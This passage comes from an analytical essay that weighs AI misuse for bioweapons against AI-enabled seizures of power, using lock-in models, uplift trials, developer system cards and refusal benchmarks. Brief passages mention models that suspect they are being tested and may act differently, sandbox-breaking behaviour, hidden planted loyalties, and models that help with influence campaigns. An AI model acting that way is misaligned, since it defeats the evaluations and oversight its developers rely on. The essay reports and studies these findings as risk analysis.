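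New technology has also changed what people value. The printing press, for example, helped spread Protestantism. The paper argues that a group that already controlled most of the world's AI could survive such changes, because hardly any invention would help a powerless faction enough to overthrow the group. It adds that the group could stop technological progress altogether if necessary.

A regime might first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to become secure for a few centuries, so its ruler would not need to plan for eternity at the start. A selfish ruler who wanted only to stay in office for life would have reason to begin, because AGI could speed up events so much that this might require a far more stable government than any that exists today.

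### Where the lock-in argument could fail

A simple model shows how much permanence requires. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the chances that a regime ends in a given year through succession, rebellion and foreign intervention. If these chances are small and stay constant, the regime lasts on average about

1 ÷ (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) years.

If the three dangers have a 2, 3 and 1 percent chance of ending the regime each year, it lasts about 17 years on average. If AI removes only the 2 percent danger from succession, the average rises to 25 years. If AI removes all three but leaves a 0.1 percent chance each year that something else ends the regime, the average is 1,000 years. To last a million years on average, the regime would have to keep the combined chance from all dangers no higher than one in a million a year.

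Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Removing one threat to a ruler adds little time in power while the others remain, so evidence that AI could help rulers with one threat is weak evidence of lock-in.

For the coups that worry Forethought, the most doubtful assumption is that the regime already dominates the world. A president who seized power in the United States would still face China, and his regime could lose a war. He might overcome his rivals or reach a settlement with them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rival powers could design AI to enforce a compromise, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such an agreement could persist even if both sides came to regret it. But either outcome would require further steps after the coup.

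Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure that AI would keep its original values. They know of no convincing reason why it couldn't, but have not ruled out every way its values might change. A regime can use majority votes among many AI systems to cancel out random drift, but votes can't correct a flaw that all the systems share, and copies of one model share most of their flaws. The obedience this report assumes at the start would have to last through centuries of new situations.

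The paper makes its most confident claim about a regime that lasts millions of years on Earth, because such a regime could avoid new situations by stopping economic growth and scientific progress. That would make lock-in easier but less attractive to rulers, who might want the growth. The paper also allows that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change, and that institutions willing to do serious moral philosophy might end up with similar values wherever they started.

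Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls the lock-in argument one of the weakest parts of the blog's own case that this century could decide humanity's long-term future. The post describes the blog's earlier treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and says it rested on some informal notes by Riedel rather than a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled much of that gap. It makes a good case that a group that already ruled the world could stay in power for a very long time, but a much weaker case that a typical coup would lead to world rule.

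Lock-in also isn't necessarily bad. A very stable institution could protect basic rights or democratic elections, and some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in something worse. How bad a permanent regime would be depends on what its rulers did once their hold on power was secure.

### Would secure rulers become kinder?

Seth Herd thinks most people with such power would behave well. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026), he imagines one person who controls an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) and can keep that power for as long as they like. An ASI is an AI far more capable than any human. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 percent, which leaves almost no probability for an outcome that is merely poor. Herd stresses that these ranges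 are guesses and that he has found almost no careful analysis by anyone else.

He begins by explaining why rulers have behaved badly. He thinks most people, including most powerful people, feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. Rulers have usually caused suffering because they feared losing power, wanted something their subjects had, or did not know what was going on. Many monarchs had reason to be afraid, since they risked torture and death if they fell. His example of ignorance is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and made it look as if he was succeeding by slaughtering so many animals that production later collapsed.

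ASI would remove all these causes. The ruler would have nobody to fear, would not need anyone's land or labour, and could get honest advice on any subject. Generosity would also cost almost nothing. Let a be the weight that a ruler gives to other people's welfare compared with their own, B the benefit of helping them, and c the cost to the ruler. The ruler helps if

a × B > c.

If c is close to zero, even a very small positive a is enough. Herd expects the ruler to improve further over the years, as security and criticism allow them to reconsider their views.

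80,000 Hours gives three reasons to hope that rule by a small group would not be a catastrophe. AI might create so much wealth that even people without political power would live better than the richest people do today. Rulers who were certain to stay in power would have no rational motive to censor or torture dissidents, though they might still do it from spite or fanaticism. And the people who end up in power might be unusually competent, or might have taken power reluctantly to stop a race to build unsafe AI. 80,000 Hours does not find these reasons particularly compelling, but thinks they are plausible enough to weigh.

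Herd developed his argument in a written debate with the blogger cousin_it, published as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). cousin_it argues that subjects have generally suffered more when their rulers were less accountable. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference.

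Leopold's example fits both theories. He had far more power than the Congolese, as cousin_it says, but he also wanted their rubber, as Herd says. cousin_it therefore adds the case of Native Americans, whose labour the early United States did not need. Herd replies that settlers wanted their land. Neither example separates the effect of absolute power from that of greed, and every historical ruler with absolute power has also had some reason to be greedy.

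cousin_it has a stronger reply to the inequality. A ruler may not want to spend resources on existing people, however rich the ruler is, because there will be other uses for them. He might prefer to create new beings that please him more, in which case c is no longer close to zero. And the ruler decides what counts as a benefit. One who believed that gay people needed conversion therapy, or that everyone should follow his religion, could have a large a and still make life miserable.

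They also disagree about the advice rulers would get. cousin_it expects rulers to demand AI that flatters them, and cites the American government's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that officials do not want AI to second-guess them. Herd thinks a superintelligent adviser would flatter a ruler only on request, and that the ruler would remember asking. But he accepts in a footnote that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this could lead rulers to tell their AI explicitly to be sycophantic. That considerably weakens his argument, which relies on honest advice to correct the ruler's other faults.

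Psychology offers only indirect evidence, because researchers cannot give volunteers absolute power for life. Herd relies on the general finding that circumstances shape behavior, and infers that very safe circumstances would bring out the best in people. From his reading on sociopathy and similar conditions, he estimates that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic towards most others. He adds that such people are overrepresented among the powerful, so the proportion among rulers could be well above 1 percent, as in the calculation about who seizes power.

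Readers of the debate doubted that security improves people. One argued that moral progress often comes from hardship, and that a ruler with endless entertainment might never seek it. The same reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and faces difficulties only on request. Another noted that many physically safe people still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed that a ruler might care about status, but thought the easiest way to be admired would be to improve people's lives.

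The behavior of today's rich is a partial test, since they could relieve much suffering at little cost to themselves. cousin_it thinks easily preventable homelessness sets a low upper limit on how good people naturally are. Herd replies that ASI would create so much wealth that even 1 percent of it would make everyone better off than anyone is now. This is a fair answer about material comfort, if the ruler gives away the 1 percent, but it doesn't address people's loss of any say in how they live.

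Herd would prefer that nobody build such AI until we understand it better, and he does not recommend dictatorship. He favours concentrated control mainly because he thinks widely shared ASI would be unstable, but also because he says the danger of misaligned AI grows with the number of developers. Without that danger he would be undecided, so even he does not claim that concentration is safer if AI is obedient, as this report assumes.

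### How long must a dictatorship last to be worse than a pandemic?

To compare a dictatorship with a pandemic we need a common unit, and one rough choice is a year of ordinary life. Let d be the share of a year's value that a person loses by living under the regime. If you would give up eight of your remaining 40 years to spend the other 32 in freedom, your d is 0.2. A regime that rules N people for T years then costs

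L(C) = d × N × T.

Suppose a pandemic kills one billion of the world's eight billion people and each victim loses 40 years. Suppose also that the survivors lose a tenth of the value of their lives for ten years while they rebuild. In billions of years of life, the loss is

L(M) = (1 × 40) + (7 × 0.1 × 10) = 47.

All these values are illustrative. A world regime with d = 0.2 loses 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 billion years of life each year, so it takes 47 ÷ 1.6, or about 29 years, to do as much harm as the pandemic. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the pandemic's probability to the regime's at which their expected losses are equal.

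| Length of world regime | Loss (billions of years of life) | Break-even ratio, P(M) ÷ P(C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 16 | 0.34 |
| 29 years | about 47 | 1 |
| 100 years | 160 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 years | 1,600 | 34 |
| 1 million years | 1.6 million | 34,000 |

If the regime lasts ten years, misuse is the greater risk unless power concentration is about three times as likely as the pandemic. If the regime lasts a thousand years, power concentration is the greater risk unless the pandemic is more than 34 times as likely.

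The result depends heavily on the kind of regime. A regime that ruled only a country of 340 million people would destroy 68 million years of life annually and take about 690 years to match the pandemic's toll. A world regime that killed a quarter of its subjects, as the Khmer Rouge did, could exceed that toll within four years, since two billion deaths at 40 lost years each come to 80 billion years of life.

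The problem also remains under Herd's optimistic forecast. The middle of his range for horrible outcomes is about 5 percent. If these outcomes destroy all the value of life (d = 1) and all others destroy none of it, the average d is 0.05, and a world regime would match the pandemic's harm after about 118 years. If life under the worst rulers would be worse than death, d is above 1 in those cases and the break-even point comes sooner.

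The calculation also assumes that the pandemic's survivors recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a catastrophe as recoverable only if people can restore both a working civilisation and a meaningful say in its future. If the survivors gave emergency powers to a ruler who never returned them, the pandemic would have caused a permanent loss as well.

### When the alternative is extinction

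Extinction changes the comparison because no survivors are left to rebuild. Let F be the total number of years that people would otherwise live from now on. Extinction loses all of F, while a permanent world regime over the same population loses d × F. The regime therefore has the greater expected loss if

P(permanent regime) × d > P(extinction).

F cancels out, so the result does not depend on how long humanity would have lasted. With d = 0.2, the regime must be more than five times as likely as extinction to rank first. If d is above 1, the regime can rank first even when it is less likely than extinction.

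Only some power grabs would become permanent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a world regime this century and a 10 percent chance that such a regime, once established, never ends. Then

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001,

so power concentration ranks first if misuse has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation from past terrorism gave about 1 in 7,000 for a century, while Ord gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics of every origin, including accidents and war.

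### Present lives or the long-term future

People who agree on every probability can still rank the risks differently, because they differ on whose lives to count. In the table below, a recoverable pandemic has a 5 percent chance and extinction through misuse has a 0.01 percent chance. A world regime also has a 5 percent chance, made up of 4.5 percent for one that lasts ten years and 0.5 percent for one that never ends.

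The third column counts only the eight billion people alive today and assumes each has 40 years left. The fourth also counts future people, using the earlier assumption that ten billion live on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years. Both columns are in billions of years of life.

| Outcome | Chance | Expected loss, people alive today | Expected loss, future people included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
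| Pandemic kills a billion, then recovery | 5% | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Extinction through misuse | 0.01% | 0.03 | 1,600 |
| World regime lasts ten years | 4.5% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| World regime never ends | 0.5% | 0.32 | 16,000 |

For people alive today, misuse has more than twice the expected loss of power concentration (2.38 against 1.04). Permanence hardly matters to this result, because even a permanent regime can harm someone with 40 years left to live for only those 40 years. If future people count equally, power concentration has ten times the expected loss of misuse, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance of a regime that never ends. The recoverable pandemic largely determined the first ranking but has almost no effect on the second.

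The ranking depends on the estimates used, whichever way the losses are counted. If a ten-year world regime killed on the scale of the Khmer Rouge, its expected loss to people alive today would rise to at least 3.6 billion years, and power concentration would rank first in both columns. If misuse had a 0.2 percent chance of causing extinction, misuse would rank first in both.

The long-term ranking depends most on the 10 percent chance that a world regime never ends, which is also the number with the least evidence. In this calculation, the loss from even a thousand-year dictatorship would be only about one part in 8,000 of the future. Hadshar, who is sceptical that anything lasts for ever, might put the chance of permanence much lower. At 1 percent, the two dangers would have the same expected loss.

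## What has been measured: misuse uplift and the capabilities behind a power grab

Most of the probabilities in the last section were illustrative, and tests of real AI systems might supply better ones. One objection to ranking power concentration first is that such tests already suggest misuse is the greater risk. Researchers have counted how many novices succeeded when they tried to make a virus with AI's help, whereas coup scenarios depend on robot armies and automated ministries that nobody has demonstrated.

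The objection is right that researchers have tested misuse more directly than power concentration. But the most realistic test found no clear benefit from AI, so this testing doesn't by itself support ranking misuse first.

### Can AI teach a novice to make a virus?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in 2025 with 153 people from around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience. They tried to learn the skills needed to make a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Everyone had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Nobody taught the participants any technique or told them which materials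 to use.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. It concludes, with some confidence, that AI did not have a large effect.

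AI looked more helpful on individual tasks. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the trial's five tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

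The trial was also too small, given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

We can use those figures to work out how much the result should change anyone's mind. Suppose you began by thinking it equally likely that AI doubles the odds and that it does nothing. A result with no significant difference has a 64 percent chance if AI doubles the odds, and about a 95 percent chance if it does nothing. Your probability for the doubling should now be

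0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40.

The probability of a moderate effect has fallen only from 50 to 40 percent. For a tripling, the same calculation gives a fall from 50 to 22 percent. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, and weak evidence against a moderate one.

A moderate effect could still matter if it applied to every stage of an attack. In Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, the example is a plan with seven steps that each have a 50 percent chance of working, so that the whole plan works less than 1 percent of the time. Olvera thinks AI gives substantial help with obtaining what an attacker needs, but that the later steps are physical and depend on skill. If AI multiplied the chance of one step by 1.42, the plan's chance would rise from 0.8 to 1.1 percent. If it did the same for all seven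 steps, the chance would be

(0.5 × 1.42)^7 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percent. Using the bottom of the trial's interval for every step gives 0.1 percent, while using the top would make success certain. An uncertainty that looks tolerable for one task therefore becomes enormous for a whole attack.

The trial also left out several steps an attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. But a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

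### Bad advice or lack of practice?

How much newer models might help depends on why AI helped the novices so little. A better model could help if they failed because the advice was wrong, but it may not help much if they failed because laboratory work takes practice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. It focused on the DNA assembly task, in which people had to choose the right fragments from a collection before doing any work by hand. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right fragments, yet only 12 finished the task, which made lack of practice look like the main obstacle.

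But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt. No one else could have succeeded, so the success rate among those with a chance was 12 of 29 (41 percent), rather than 12 of 56 (21 percent). If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right approach and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

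Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but a trial is still needed to measure it. Someone can get correct advice about fragments without learning what healthy cells look like, and both groups in the original trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

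Computer-based tests had led people to expect much more. METR (2026) reports that o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Some of the tasks took up to 13 hours, but none involved handling a sample.

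Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on 322 virology questions, experts averaged 22 percent, novices using AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. So the novices did worse than the AI would have done without them. People may get better at using AI, and AI agents may need less input from their users, but someone still has to carry out the model's recommendations in a laboratory.

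Specialists disagree about how much skill that takes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals may rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which many people had expected to be hard. But very few completed the whole sequence.

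### What developers say about newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, or any such trial with experienced biologists. Most of the public evidence about the newest models comes from system cards, in which developers describe their own tests.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It came to the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

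The CB-1 judgement and the trial can both be right, because the judgement covers models a year newer and its threshold concerns people with some technical background. Anthropic also uses the judgement to decide which safeguards to apply, and a cautious company might make it before anyone had shown that the model could help a person through the whole process.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show how hard it is to judge the second threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two scientific scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of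 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to exaggerate how novel its ideas were. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have been high enough.

A developer's safeguards also protect only the models it controls. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team found open-weight models quite close in capability to the best closed ones, with safeguards that were cheap and easy to remove. Her team can test some of the steps towards an attack, but it is very hard to test how much AI would help with all the steps together.

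There is also a little evidence about who might attempt misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). This is far from proof that the scientists intended to develop weapons, but the main laboratory trial deliberately excluded anyone with their training.

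### What forecasters expect

For now, turning these results into a probability of an attack means asking experts. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those figures amount to about 3 and 14 percent.

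That condition appears to hold now, since Hindustan Times describes the latest models' scores as on a par with those of teams of top virologists. But "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents and government programmes as well as terrorism, so the 1.5 percent estimate isn't for terrorism alone.

The trial also gives reason to doubt that experts can predict how much AI helps people in a laboratory. Beforehand, experts and skilled forecasters expected 12 percent of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. They overestimated both the novices' ability and the effect of AI. They may have made the same mistake about attackers, although a forecast about 2025 models is weak evidence of how well they would judge 2027 models.

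Still, researchers have surveyed experts about misuse and run a trial that tested some of the experts' assumptions. For an AI-enabled coup, the best-known figure remains Davidson's rough guess of a 10 percent chance in the United States.

### The parts of a coup that researchers have tested

Nobody can run a randomised trial of coups. But a plotter would need several capabilities, and researchers have tested some of them separately.

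| What plotters would need AI to do | What researchers have tested | What they have not tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuade people | Arguments and appeals for donations | Persuading officers to join an illegal plot |
| Run covert influence campaigns | Simulated campaigns, and writing false claims for states | Whether such campaigns keep a ruler in office |
| Break into important computer systems | Finding and exploiting software faults | Taking over a state's systems and holding them |
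| Pull far ahead of rivals | Research speed inside an AI company | A full intelligence explosion |
| Hide a secret loyalty | Small experiments with planted aims | A developer that hides the loyalty from inspectors |
| Hold a capital with robots | No known public test | Whether they could defeat police and crowds |
| Run ministries without willing officials | No known public test | Whether AI could keep a government working |

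Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A coup plotter would have to ask officers for much more than a donation, since they may go to prison if the coup fails. But if Singh is right about coups, the plotter might only need to convince soldiers that the coup was succeeding.

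Anthropic also tests how well its models can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with less safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Governments already run such campaigns. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) collected more than 2,100 examples of authoritarian states trying to influence opinion in other countries and asked 17 models to help with similar work. Most of the models could be made to help at least some of the time, and some invented details that made a claim more harmful than the original. The benchmark doesn't cover rulers who deceive their own citizens, but much of the writing would be the same.

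Cybersecurity tests are quite advanced. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities its models could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed faults that Mythos found. These figures come from Anthropic, but AISI's tests of earlier models also found large advances in cyber capability.

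Finding a software vulnerability is much easier than controlling an army's network while its owners try to take it back. Anthropic says it saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. Cyber results are also poor evidence for which danger is greater, because terrorists and coup plotters could use the same skills and differ instead in their access to the strongest models.

The evidence on automated AI research is harder to interpret. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In September the company said its measures did not show that AI had sustainably doubled the pace of development. In November thezvi cited a METR report that estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as three. He thinks this makes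 it hard for Anthropic to maintain that it has not crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research.

The case Forethought cites, in which better software brings three years of progress in four months, would need a pace

36 ÷ 4 = 9 times

the recent rate. Even the high end of METR's range is only a third of that. The comparison is rough, because researchers may work faster without AI systems improving at the same rate. But it gives us something to watch, and it would be a mistake to describe the capability as wholly imaginary when a company's staff may already be working almost twice as fast.

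By contrast, there is the least evidence for the parts of a coup that most resemble science fiction. No public test has shown that machines could hold a city against a hostile population. The tests also don't measure the effects of combining abilities, such as a plan that uses hacked messages to make each army unit think the others have already surrendered.

Some routes to power need much less capable AI than a robot coup does. The study of facial recognition in China measured how police AI affected actual unrest, while no misuse trial has measured AI's effect on actual terrorism. So the objection that nobody has demonstrated the necessary capabilities applies much more to a robot coup than to a government's surveillance of its opponents.

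### Will models help people take power?

A model that can help with a power grab will not necessarily do so. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, to see whether they would help. The researchers know of no earlier test of this kind.

The researchers wrote 576 English requests that would shift power in one of three ways: the user gains power without taking it from anyone, someone else loses power, or the user takes someone else's power. They added 192 requests that shifted no power but that models often refuse for other reasons. None of the requests specified a method, so a refusal could not be an objection to the method. An automated judge counted any response that gave no significant help as a refusal.

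On average, the models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power, 14.5 percent of requests to reduce someone else's, and 23.6 percent of requests to take it. The models seemed to object to taking power in particular, because the last figure was 6 points higher than the other two combined. They also refused more often when more people stood to lose:

| Who would lose power | Refusals of requests to take it |
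| --- | --- |
| One person | 13.8% |
| A whole society | 41.3% |

It is mildly reassuring that the requests closest to a coup met the most resistance, but the models still gave significant help with nearly 60 percent of those requests. The strictest model refused about 35 percent of all the power-shifting requests and the most compliant refused only 1 percent, so a user who meets a refusal can try another model.

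The requests involved no illegal or harmful methods, so the 60 percent figure does not show how often AI would help with a coup. A good assistant should help a party that is trying to defeat the government at the next election, even though that party is seeking power in a matter that affects a whole society. The models refused requests set in government more often than average, but they tended to do the same when the requests shifted no power, which suggests that they may simply be more cautious about politics.

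The test may also make models look stricter than they are in practice. Each conversation had only one message, so nobody tried again after a refusal. Martorell and colleagues also turned off the step-by-step reasoning that many models can do before answering. In a preliminary check with eight models, turning it on reduced refusals.

The bigger limitation for this debate is that *PowerBench* covers only ordinary users. The leaders of an AI company could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse them, so a high refusal rate would show only that customers can't get help with a power grab.

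System cards cover this danger less. The categories Anthropic lists under its scaling policy are chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Anthropic instructs Claude not to help anyone seize power, but it doesn't list such help as a category. It tests influence campaigns and surveillance separately, and reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on both in long conversations.

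Any test of behaviour can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model might refuse to help with a coup it recognised as staged but still help with a real one.

### What missing tests can and can't tell us

Nobody has tested whether an automated army would obey an order to close a legislature. The lack of a test is poor evidence that the danger is small, because it would be just as likely if such armies were going to be extremely dangerous as if they were going to be harmless.

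Researchers have also tested misuse more because it is easier to test. They can learn something about biological terrorism from one novice working in a laboratory, with a harmless virus in place of a deadly one. A coup is harder to study because it depends on how thousands of people and machines respond to one another, and researchers have no harmless substitute for an army. Ranking dangers by how much data we have would therefore give more weight to those that are easy to study.

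The opposite mistake is to treat a measurement of a capability as a measurement of the risk of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step in a chain doesn't automatically support the whole chain. This applies to both misuse and power concentration. A novice who can make a harmless virus is still far from being able to carry out an attack, and doubling a company's research speed would not bring it close to controlling a state.

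The objection is stronger as a claim about timing. An attacker could use models that exist now, and the mistakes that held novices back in 2025 seem to be disappearing. A robot army would take years to build even if the software were ready. Someone focused on the next two or three years therefore has some reason to give misuse more weight than a military coup. That reason weakens over a longer period, because we can learn little from today's tests about systems that don't yet exist.

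### What results would change the ranking?

A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would be especially useful, but it would have to be larger. Suppose researchers wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in completion from p₁ = 6.6 percent to p₂ = 13.2 percent, using the usual 5 percent test. Each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 320 people,

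roughly four times as many as in the first trial. A clear doubling would make the probability of misuse higher, and a jump to 40 or 50 percent would make it hard to argue that practical skill still protects us. If the larger trial found no difference, it would give much better support to those who think laboratory work is a lasting obstacle.

A trial with trained biologists might matter even more, because they already have the hands-on skill that novices lack, and the FBI blamed a scientist for the anthrax letters. If AI only helped them work a little faster, they would be about as dangerous as they are now. But if it helped them do things that previously took a team of specialists, the number of people capable of a serious attack could grow quickly, and Anthropic would presumably have to say that a model had reached CB-2.

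On the other side, a lasting speed-up in AI research well above three times would make a decisive lead more plausible, especially if it came from a model that outsiders couldn't use. If the speed-up stayed near two times while rivals remained a few months behind, a company would find it much harder to gain a decisive lead. Researchers could also order the AI in a simulated military force to surround a legislature, disguise the order in different ways, and publish how often it obeyed. Reliable refusals would suggest a lower risk of a coup only if the army used the same version of the AI and its commanders couldn't retrain it.

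The everyday forms of power concentration would be easier to test. A mock tax office would need only AI agents, invented taxpayers and a manager who quietly selects the opposition's donors for audit. Researchers could measure how often the agents noticed the pattern, and whether seeing all the files together instead of one at a time made a difference. If the agents usually carried on with the audits, that would be direct evidence for Barak's worry about the tax agency. If models from every major supplier usually stopped and alerted someone outside the office, an official who wanted to target opponents this way would have to ask somebody to train a model for it.

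## Whether preventing misuse requires concentrating power

Governments and AI companies have to decide who may use the strongest AI long before anyone has run these tests. Limiting it to a few trusted users makes it harder for terrorists to get, but gives those users an advantage over everyone else that wider access would reduce.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes this as a choice between control and distribution. At the control end, governments restrict the leading models to themselves and trusted parties, keep AI research secret and limit open-weight models. At the distribution end, they spread access widely and require more openness about how officials and laboratories use AI. He expects neither extreme to turn out well.

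The ranking of the two dangers matters here because a restriction can trade one for the other. Suppose a restriction makes the billion-death pandemic from the earlier comparison 3 percentage points less likely and a world regime 1 point more likely. The pandemic would cost 47 billion years of life, so the restriction saves

0.03 × 47 = 1.41 billion years

in expectation. A regime that lasted a century would cost 160 billion, so the restriction also adds an expected loss of 1.6 billion years and does slightly more harm than good. If the regime lasted only ten years, the added loss would be 0.16 billion, and the restriction would be clearly worthwhile.

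### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The case for control is strongest if some technologies are too dangerous for a free society to survive. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can uninvent a technology once it has been drawn.

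Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have closed physics departments, but somebody would have rediscovered or leaked the secret. Governments might also have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom thinks it was luck that real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

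He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

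Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter from mass destruction. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped a share s of them, the expected number of destroyed cities would be

8,000 × (1 − s).

If police stopped 99 percent of the attacks, 80 cities would still be ruined. To keep the expected number of ruined cities below one, police would have to stop nearly 99.99 percent.

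Bostrom imagines a state doing this by having everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers respond to anything suspicious, sending a drone or a police unit if necessary. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. Every country would have to take part, because a pandemic that killed billions could start in one that refused. So he thinks protection against every kind of black ball would require strong global governance as well as surveillance.

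Governments also could not safely wait until they saw the danger, because a surveillance system of this kind would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before an attack.

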